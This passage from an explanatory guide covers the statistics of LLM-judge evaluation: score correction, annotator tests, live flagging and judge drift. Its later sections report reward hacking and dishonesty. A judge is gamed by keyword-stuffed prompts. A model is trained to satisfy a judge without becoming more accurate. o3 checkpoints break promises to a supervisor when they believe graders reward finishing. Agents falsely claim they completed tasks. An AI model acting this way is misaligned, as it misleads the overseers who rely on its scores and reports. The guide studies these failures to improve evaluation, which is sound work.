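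Fiedler recommends measuring *J* separately for each system and reporting the difference with an interval. If the interval excludes zero, the systems shouldn't share a correction, but an interval that includes zero isn't enough to justify sharing one. In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate and the interval included zero, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

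A model judge's errors can also differ between human and machine writing. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), a model scored teaching assistants' feedback lower than human raters did, and scored a language model's feedback higher than they did. Correcting both sets of scores with the same error rates would have left that bias in place.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another correction skips the error rates and measures the judge's average mistake directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have many machine predictions and few measurements. For a judge, the estimate is

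corrected average = judge's average on all answers + average of (human score − judge's score) on the hand-scored answers

Suppose the judge's average score is 0.80 on all 5,000 answers. On a random 200 that staff also scored, the judge's average is 0.81 and the human average is 0.74. The judge's average is 0.07 too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate for all 5,000 is 0.80 − 0.07 = 0.73. The method also works for scores from 1 to 5, where sensitivity and specificity don't apply.

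The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √(variance of (judge − human)/*n* + variance of judge/*N*)

where *n* is the number of hand-scored answers and *N* the number that only the judge scored. The interval is narrow when the judge's mistakes vary little from answer to answer, even if they are large on average. A judge that always scored exactly half a point too high would be easy to correct.

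To compare the methods, suppose that staff passed 148 of the 200 answers. The judge accepted 142 of those and 20 of the 52 bad ones. The same data then give:

| Method | Estimated pass rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw score | 80% | ±1.1 points |
| Hand scores alone | 74% | ±6.1 points |
| Error-rate correction | 72% | ±7.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 73% | ±5.0 points |
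| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 73% | ±4.7 points |

The raw score is the furthest from the other estimates, yet it has the narrowest margin, because that margin accounts for the choice of answers but not for the judge's mistakes. When Lee and colleagues simulated 10,000 evaluations at each of 21 true pass rates, intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true rate, except at a few of the 21. Intervals around the corrected score contained it about 95% of the time.

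The error-rate correction does worse here than ignoring the judge and using the 200 hand scores. Lee and colleagues found that, if a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85 for the correction to beat hand scores alone when half the answers are good, and above about 0.89 when 80% are good. They tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two replies, and none was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark.

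Prediction-powered inference is the better choice when the hand-scored answers are a random sample of the answers being estimated. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in this case its variance is smaller than that of the error-rate correction in large samples. But with a poor judge, its interval can still be wider than one from hand scores alone. The tuned version, *PPI++* (2023), avoids this by giving the judge less weight when its scores are less informative:

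estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on all answers − judge's average on the hand-scored answers)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. In the example, the best value is about 0.7. Tuning λ can't make up for a very bad judge, however. In Fiedler's biology comparison, the tuned method correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8, and its interval did not contain the true value.

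### When the hand-scored sample no longer fits

Every correction assumes that the hand-scored answers resemble the rest, but how they must resemble them depends on the method. The error-rate correction assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both groups. Prediction-powered inference assumes that the judge's average error is the same, and that can differ just because one group has a larger share of bad answers.

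Suppose the shop keeps using the 200 hand scores from the example after an update to the assistant:

| What the update did | True rate | Judge's raw score | Error-rate correction | Prediction-powered inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More bad answers of the same kinds | 50% | 67% | 50% | 60% |
| New mistakes, so that the judge now rejects only 30% of bad answers | 60% | 86% | 82% | 79% |

In the first row, the error-rate correction still works, which is the main reason Lee and colleagues prefer it. With this correction, a team can also add known failures from elsewhere to improve its estimate of specificity, as long as the judge catches them at about the same rate as live failures. In the second row, both corrections fail badly, and the team couldn't tell from the judge's scores.

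A correction can stop fitting when customers ask about different topics, just as it can when the model changes. One based on questions about durations won't suit a month when most customers ask about accidental damage. If the shop knows the topic of each question, it can correct the scores for each topic separately and weight the results by how often customers ask about that topic. After a change of model, judge or prompt, the shop needs fresh hand scores.

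All of this treats the human scores as right, so any mistake that staff share will carry over into the corrected score.

### The alternative annotator test

A team might instead want to know whether the judge could take the place of one of its human raters. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure for deciding this:

1. At least three people score the same random sample of answers, usually 50 to 100, and the judge scores them too.
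2. The team sets one person aside, say Ana. For each answer, it compares how well Ana's score and the judge's score match those of the remaining people.
3. It calculates how often the judge does at least as well as Ana, and how often Ana does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
4. A paired *t*-test checks whether the judge's figure is higher than Ana's minus an allowance, ε, for the judge's lower cost. The suggested allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers.
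5. The team repeats this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose that on 100 answers the judge matches the other annotators better than Ana does 12 times, Ana does better 18 times, and they tie on the other 70. Counting ties for both, the judge's figure is 0.82 and Ana's is 0.88. The judge wins with an allowance of 0.2 (*p* ≈ 0.006) but not with an allowance of 0.1 (*p* ≈ 0.23). A judge can therefore pass even if it is somewhat worse than the people it replaces, and the allowance is largest for experts, whose judgement is presumably the hardest to replace.

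Calderon and colleagues tried six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. Two of the models couldn't process images, so only four took part in the image tasks. With a plain prompt, the results were:

| Task | Models that passed |
|---|---|
| Star ratings of restaurant reviews | 6 of 6 |
| Sentiment about aspects of a restaurant | 5 of 6 |
| Framing of climate news | 5 of 6 |
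| Relationship between two associated words | 2 of 6 |
| Emotional support for queer young people | 2 of 6 |
| Quality of prompts | 2 of 6 |
| Features of skin lesions in images | 2 of 4 |
| Descriptions of abstract shapes | 1 of 4 |
| Comparisons of chatbot conversations | 0 of 6 |
| Quality of summaries | 0 of 6 |

The models passed in 25 of 56 attempts. With four worked examples in the prompt, two models also passed on summaries, so at least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets. The tasks that no model passed with a plain prompt are the ones most similar to grading a chatbot's answers.

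The group's follow-up, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), used newer models and removed the requirement that the same people score every answer, which many teams can't meet. The test repeatedly draws three human scores per answer, replaces one with the judge's, and checks that disagreement on the panel doesn't rise by more than 10%. With a prompt that asked for reasoning, 71 of 201 pairings of a judge and a dataset passed (35%). When each judge could use its best prompt, 95 passed (47%), though choosing the best of several prompts on the same data favours the judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one prompt. About 100 answers were often enough for the test.

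Passing the test justifies using this judge, with this prompt, in place of another rater from the same pool on similar answers, but it doesn't justify reporting the judge's raw pass rate. The judge may make about as many mistakes as Ana, but hers may be split evenly between false passes and false fails while nearly all of the judge's are false passes. The judge could then pass the test and still overstate the shop's pass rate, so its scores would need correcting.

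Passing also means little when nearly all answers get the same score. In the summary data, people gave 89% of summaries a 5 for consistency with the source. Mistral passed on that criterion apparently because it also gave mostly 5s, although its scores across all the criteria barely correlated with people's. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, even a judge that answered at random began to pass once agreement among the human raters fell below 0.1, so they recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2.

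### Sample sizes, pairs and repeated questions

Once a judge has scored thousands of answers, the hand-scored sample accounts for most of the uncertainty. In the shop's example, increasing the number of judge-scored answers from 5,000 to 50,000 would reduce the margin for prediction-powered inference only from 5.0 points to 4.9. Hand-scoring another 200 answers would reduce it to 3.6.

The number of hand scores needed depends heavily on the case. Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 are enough for an error-rate interval less than 10 points wide. But the judge in that example passes 30% of answers and has a specificity of 0.7, so the corrected pass rate is zero and the half of the interval below zero is cut off. If the same judge passed 70% of answers, the team would need about 540 hand scores, split equally between good and bad answers.

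Comparing two versions on the same questions takes fewer. Suppose staff also score the previous version's answers to the 200 questions:

| | Old version right | Old version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **New version right** | 128 | 20 |
| **New version wrong** | 8 | 44 |

The new version is right on 74% and the old one on 68%. Treating these as two unrelated samples gives a difference of 6 points with a margin of 8.9, so the improvement could be chance. But both versions faced the same easy and hard questions, and only the 28 questions where they differ affect the comparison. The paired margin is

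1.96 × √((28/200 − 0.06²)/200) = 0.051

or 5.1 points, which puts the improvement between about 1 and 11 points.

Repeated questions can make a result look more certain than it is. If the shop asks 100 questions five times each, it has 500 answers but not 500 independent ones, because an assistant that gets a question wrong once will probably get it wrong again. With *k* answers per question and a correlation of *r* between answers to the same question, the number of answers that count is

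total answers / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

If *r* is 0.6, the 500 answers give as much information as about 147 independent ones. At a pass rate of 80%, the margin of error is 6.5 points instead of 3.5. The same applies to paraphrases of a question and to several turns of one conversation. Running the judge five times on the same answer reduces the judge's random variation but adds no new answers.

For more complicated calculations, the *bootstrap* gives an interval without a formula. A script draws questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the corrected score. It repeats this a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Fiedler resamples the hand-scored and judge-only questions separately, and keeps both systems' answers to a question together. If each question was asked several times, a team should likewise draw whole questions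 with all their answers.

### Writing up the result

Fiedler's checklist for reports asks whether the scores are raw or corrected, which method corrected them, and whether the systems shared a hand-scored sample. It also asks for the judge's error rates and an explanation of what the intervals cover. For the shop, a results paragraph might read:

> Version 12 of the assistant answers an estimated 73% of customers' questions correctly (95% interval 68% to 78%). The judge (model and prompt versions in the appendix) passed 80% of 5,000 answers, each to a different question, drawn at random from September's conversations. Staff scored a random 200 of these without seeing the judge's verdicts. The 73% estimate comes from using prediction-powered inference to adjust the judge's pass rate by the average difference between its verdicts and the staff scores. On those 200, the judge accepted 142 of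 148 good answers (96%, interval 91% to 98%) and rejected 32 of 52 bad ones (62%, interval 48% to 74%). On the same 200 questions, staff passed 74% of version 12's answers and 68% of version 11's, an improvement of 6 points (paired interval 1 to 11). Two people scored each answer by hand, with a kappa of 0.80, and a third settled their disagreements. The judge returned a verdict on every answer. The intervals cover the choice of questions, but not mistakes by staff or variation between runs of the judge. The correction applies to version 12 and September's mix of topics, and a change to the assistant, the judge or the topics would require new hand scores.

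## Monitoring a live product with automated scores

Before launch, the team used automated scores to learn what share of the assistant's answers were good. Once the assistant is answering customers, the team also wants to use them to find individual bad answers soon enough to fix whatever caused them. Live questions come without reference answers, so the judge has to work from the policy text or from the answer alone. Real failures should be rare by this stage, and someone has to spend a few minutes checking each answer the judge flags.

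### Why most flags are false

Suppose the assistant writes 100,000 answers in a month, of which 100 are seriously wrong. The judge flags all 100, but it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,900:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bad** | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| **Good** | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| **Total** | 1,099 | 98,901 | 100,000 |

Only 9% of the flagged answers are bad. If each takes five minutes to check, staff would spend about 92 hours on them, including 83 hours on good answers.

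The same judge would have looked excellent before launch. On a test set with 200 bad answers and 800 good ones, it would raise 208 flags, and 96% of them would be real. The share of flags that are real is the judge's precision:

precision = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

where *b* is the share of answers that are bad, *c* is the share of bad answers that the judge catches, and *f* is its false fail rate. Only *b* differs between the two cases. For half of the live flags to be real, the false fail rate would have to drop from 1% to about 0.1%. A few hundred hand scores can't confirm a rate that low, because even a judge with no false fails on 300 good answers could have a true rate of up to 1%.

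The false fail rate can also rise when a judge moves from test cases to live ones. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested ways of finding facts missing from clinical notes. One method flagged 2.7% of complete notes in a constructed benchmark, but 22.4% of real notes in which reviewers had found nothing missing. The reviewers may have overlooked some omissions, so the true increase could be smaller.

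### The flood of flags at MagicSchool

MagicSchool makes AI tools that millions of teachers use. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how false flags overwhelmed the company's analysts. MagicSchool has 21 evaluators, each an LLM judge with a rubric for one type of failure, such as mishandling a student's distress, excessive praise, factual errors or a response that breaks off. They score responses after the fact to help the company improve its products, while a separate moderation system alerts teachers in real time.

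Over six months, MagicSchool ran 2.5 million evaluations, and about 140,000 of them (5.6%) returned a fail. The team then had a second language model re-examine these failures, and it confirmed about 8,400 of them (6%).

This is strong evidence that the flags were unreliable, but it doesn't prove that 94% were false, because the second model could also be wrong. Some flags that look false turn out to be right. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), people reviewed 25 flagged answers that had avoided the false claim being tested for. None of the flags was clearly a false alarm. In 22 cases the judge had flagged a different error, 2 flags came from labelling mistakes, and 1 was unclear.

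The first of MagicSchool's three changes was to run the same judge up to five times on a response and flag it only if it failed every time. The evaluator stops as soon as the response passes once, so most good responses still need only about one call. Responses with split verdicts go to a lower-priority list.

Repeating a judge removes only the errors that vary from run to run. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that errors in repeated runs of the same judge were correlated at 0.66 to 0.97. At MagicSchool, running each of three evaluators three times instead of once cut flags by about 40% on average. If each run had independently failed 1% of good responses, nearly all the false flags would have disappeared. A 40% cut would leave the shop with about 600 false flags a month and raise its precision only from 9% to 14%, even if it removed no correct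 flags.

The second change was to choose a judge model for each type of failure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled most judgements about tone, writing and teaching, GPT-5.4 handled most checks of structure and mathematics, and the cheaper Haiku 4.5 ran one evaluator.

The third change made the rubrics more lenient. Depending on the evaluator, a failure now had to be unambiguous, dominate the response, or be evident from the whole response rather than one checklist item. For example, under the old rubric for excessive praise, a response could fail for three phrases of praise close together, even if it was warm feedback that also contained specific corrections. The new rubric requires at least five such phrases, and the praise must be obvious on a first reading and crowd out the teaching.

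Rohlfs and colleagues didn't test the three changes separately, but their records suggest the rubrics mattered most. The reading-level evaluator went from flagging 11.3% of test cases to none, with only a single run of the judge. But softening a rubric also changes what the score measures. A good response with one careless sentence may now pass by design, so a lower failure rate doesn't mean the product has improved.

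### How much precision improved

The team measured the effect on 2,482 synthetic prompts, designed to be difficult, with ordinary responses from Sonnet 4.5:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Real failures among them | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |

Rohlfs and colleagues list several reasons for caution. People checked all 88 later flags by hand, but the team checked the original 4,002 with a mixture of fixed rules and human review. The rules may have discarded some real failures, which could help explain why the number of real failures went up. But discarded failures can't account for much of the improvement in precision, because even if 43 of the original flags had been real, precision would have been only 1.1%.

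The team also chose its final settings using these same 2,482 cases and kept no separate test set, so the later precision is probably too high. Precision on live traffic could be lower because real failures may be rarer there, or higher because ordinary requests are easier to judge than edge cases.

Most of the confirmed failures were broken or truncated responses. The evaluators for these two faults raised 30 of the 88 flags, and all 30 were real. The other 19 evaluators raised 58 flags, of which 13 (22%) were real. All 20 flags for incomplete responses were false. An analyst reading flags about safety, tone or teaching should therefore expect the share that are real to be much lower than the overall rate of 49%.

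### What 100% capture means

To check that the evaluators still caught serious failures while raising fewer flags, MagicSchool wrote 570 severe cases. The final evaluators caught all of them. Before the changes, the median evaluator already caught 100% and the worst caught 73.3%.

This is good evidence that the softer rubrics still catch blatant failures. It doesn't show what share of real failures they catch, because the team invented the cases and deliberately made them clear. Human reviewers checked each case and dropped the borderline ones. The team also kept only cases that several LLM judges agreed were failures, which removed many that a judge would probably miss.

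The perfect score also partly reflects how the evaluators were selected, because the team deployed evaluators for the most serious failures only if they caught every case of those failures. The team rejected one proposed safety rubric because it passed a response that answered a student's academic question but ignored the student's distress.

The samples are also small, with between 12 and 79 cases per evaluator. Based on 95% confidence intervals, an evaluator that caught 12 out of 12 failures could have a true detection rate as low as 73.5%, and one that caught 79 out of 79 could have a rate as low as 95.4%. These bounds apply only to similarly obvious failures.

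Requiring every run to fail an answer before it counts as a fail could do more harm on borderline cases, where a single lenient run lets a bad answer pass. MagicSchool accepts this risk because its evaluators guide product decisions, and Rohlfs and colleagues say the rule would not suit front-line moderation.

### When the judge changes

At MagicSchool, the pass rate for factual accuracy once fell from 97% to 11% in a single day because a vendor had upgraded the judge model. The team had to spend time confirming that only the measurement had changed.

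The simplest protection is to call a fixed version of the judge, because some model names point to the current version, whatever it is. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the name "chat-latest" moved to a new version on 24 November 2026, and that the underlying version will keep changing. A team using that name for its judge would have switched judges that day without changing its code.

A fixed version won't stay available indefinitely. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, according to its *Model deprecations* page. The shop therefore also needs a way to detect changes and a plan for switching.

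To detect changes, it can have the current judge regularly rescore a set of saved answers with human scores, as it would before a toolkit update. Comparing these scores with the live ones helps to show what changed:

| Live scores | Scores on saved answers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fall | Steady | The assistant or the customers' questions changed |
| Fall | Fall | The judge changed, and the assistant may have changed too |
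| Steady | Rise or fall | The judge changed, perhaps hiding a change in the assistant |

A shift from 97% to 11% would be obvious from 20 saved answers, but detecting smaller shifts takes more. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated a live product whose judge changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which moved average scores by at most about 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale. With 200 saved answers and one rescored for every five live answers, the monitor detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 saved answers and one rescored for every 20 live answers, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

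Repeating an ordinary significance test makes a false alarm more likely. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, so 20 independent checks have a 64% chance of at least one. Li repeated such a test after every rescored answer, and it raised an alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

Li's alternative works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. The monitor starts with a stake of 1. To look for a harsher judge, it multiplies the stake after each rescored answer by

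1 + λ(*q* − *g*)

where *g* is the gap between the judge's score and the human score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, *q* is the average gap before monitoring began, and λ is the size of the bet. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and the chance that the stake ever grows tenfold is at most 10%. The team can therefore check after every answer and raise an alarm at 10. When it watches several criteria in both directions, the threshold has to be higher.

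### Running two judges side by side

Before switching judges, the team should run the old and new ones on the same answers. OpenAI similarly advises developers replacing a model to compare outputs on representative requests before moving live traffic.

A newer judge isn't necessarily stricter or better. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared the scores that old and new versions of three open models gave the same research proposals. One new version was clearly more lenient than the old one, and another showed only weak signs of being stricter. The third, Mistral Small 3.2, gave 93% of proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal, so a team that read only the explanations might not have noticed the identical scores.

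Zhang and Yang propose about 200 judge calls on a varied set of saved items before a switch, with a different response to each kind of change:

- If the new judge barely separates good items from bad ones, or gives more than half of all items the same score, the team shouldn't use it.
- If it ranks items differently, beyond the normal variation between runs, the team should rescore old items or keep the old judge.
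- If it is only stricter or more lenient, the team can adjust the scores.

They set the thresholds after seeing much of their data, so the values are only a starting point. The rule about identical scores doesn't suit pass/fail verdicts, because most answers should get the same verdict if the product is good.

A small check can also underestimate the effect of switching judges. When Zhang and Yang replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, the two judges gave different pass/fail results for 12.5% of 48 saved proposals, but for 33% of a larger pool. Adjusting the scores reduced the 33% to 19%.

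The shop could therefore run both judges on live answers for two weeks. Suppose that among 10,000 answers, the old judge flags 120 and the new one 300, with 90 flagged by both. Staff read the 30 that only the old judge flagged and find 6 real failures. They also read 50 of the 210 that only the new judge flagged and find 5 failures, which suggests about 21 among the 210. The new judge would catch about 15 more failures than the old one but flag 180 more answers. Whether the switch is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed failure does.

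### When the score becomes the target

A score accurate enough for monitoring can become misleading once people tune the product to raise it. A developer who tries 30 versions of the assistant's instructions and keeps the highest-scoring one will favour wording that raises the judge's score, whether or not it helps customers.

Automated tuning can quickly raise a score without improving the product. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a contract review system in which one language model rewrote another's prompt and kept changes that raised the score from a language model judge. The judge gave higher scores to explanations with certain keywords, so the new prompt instructed the reviewing model to wrap every explanation in them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no better at identifying faulty clauses.

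Wahi recommends setting some cases aside before tuning starts and never showing them to the model that rewrites the prompt. On a set of 100 cases, tuning raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for tuning and by 10.5 points on the 19 held back. This suggests that the gain didn't come only from fitting the prompt to particular cases. But if the same judge scores both groups, a keyword trick that fools the judge will raise the pass rate on both. Only human scoring, or a check that doesn't depend on the judge's preferences, can show whether the answers improved.

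The effect can be stronger when a score is used to train the model itself. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small model on school maths problems, rewarding answers that a judge accepted without seeing the correct solution. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without much reasoning, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy was much smaller when it could reason. Even when three judges had to approve an answer unanimously, they accepted 55% of the wrong answers in one run. Having the judge commit to its own answer first cut its false pass rate from 71.9% to 1.2%. That works for arithmetic but not for facts like the shop's warranty period.

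A trained model may also learn to do whatever it believes its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards helpful behaviour, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that aims to help its users.

To tell them apart, the researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents such as news articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward a certain style of code and that users prefer the opposite, and the other copy learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

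grader gap = rate of the style when graders reward it − rate of the style when graders reward its opposite

A model that follows its users would have a negative gap, and one that follows its grader would have a positive gap. Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and on short programming tasks it correctly identified that party every time. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of training, before any safety training. On average, later versions followed the grader more than earlier ones did.

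They also tested honesty, with a task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports how often it broke the promise:

| | Believes graders reward finishing the task | Believes graders reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late version | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

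The late version could therefore score well on an honesty test if it recognised that the test rewarded honesty, even though it broke its promise most of the time when it believed that graders wanted something else. These were unreleased versions in artificial situations, and the strength of the trend varied between tasks, so the figures don't predict how a finished product will behave. They do show why a good score can be a poor guide to how a model behaves when it believes that nobody is grading it or that the grader wants something different.

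### Checking answers that nobody flagged

If staff read only flagged answers, they can measure the judge's precision but not how much it misses, which may be a lot. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied AI agents that claimed to have completed a task when they hadn't. When the strongest LLM judge flagged 10% of the agents' records, it found only 13% of these false claims, hardly better than picking records at random. A small classifier trained for the purpose found 72%. For refunds, the shop can check its database instead.

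For other answers, staff have to read a sample of those that passed. If they read *n* random answers and find no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 300 answers, that limit is 1%. Among the shop's 98,901 unflagged answers, a 1% rate would mean about 990 missed failures, ten times as many as the judge caught. To lower the limit to 0.1%, staff would have to read 3,000 answers and find no failures.

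No small team can do that every month, but it can build up evidence gradually:

1. **Each week, draw 100 random answers from those that passed.** Mix in some flagged answers and hide the judge's verdicts, so that staff don't expect every answer to be good.
2. **Read another 50 from places where failures are likely.** These could include split verdicts, customer complaints, new products and topics where the policy has just changed. Keep their results separate from the random sample's.
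3. **Score both samples from the current policy, with the same rubric and checks as before launch.**
4. **Combine weeks only while conditions stay the same.** After 30 weeks, the random sample will contain 3,000 answers, but an update to the assistant, judge or policy starts a new count.
5. **Add confirmed misses to a set of known failures and test every new judge prompt on it.** Leave the original saved answers unchanged, because their scores need to stay comparable over time.

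If staff read a random sample of 300 of the 98,901 answers that passed and find one bad one, the best estimate is about 330 missed failures, with a 95% interval from roughly 10 to 1,800. That interval is too wide for the team to report a useful capture rate, but it should look for similar answers straight away. If the bad answer promised cover for accidental damage, searching the month's conversations for "accidental damage" could find the others within minutes.
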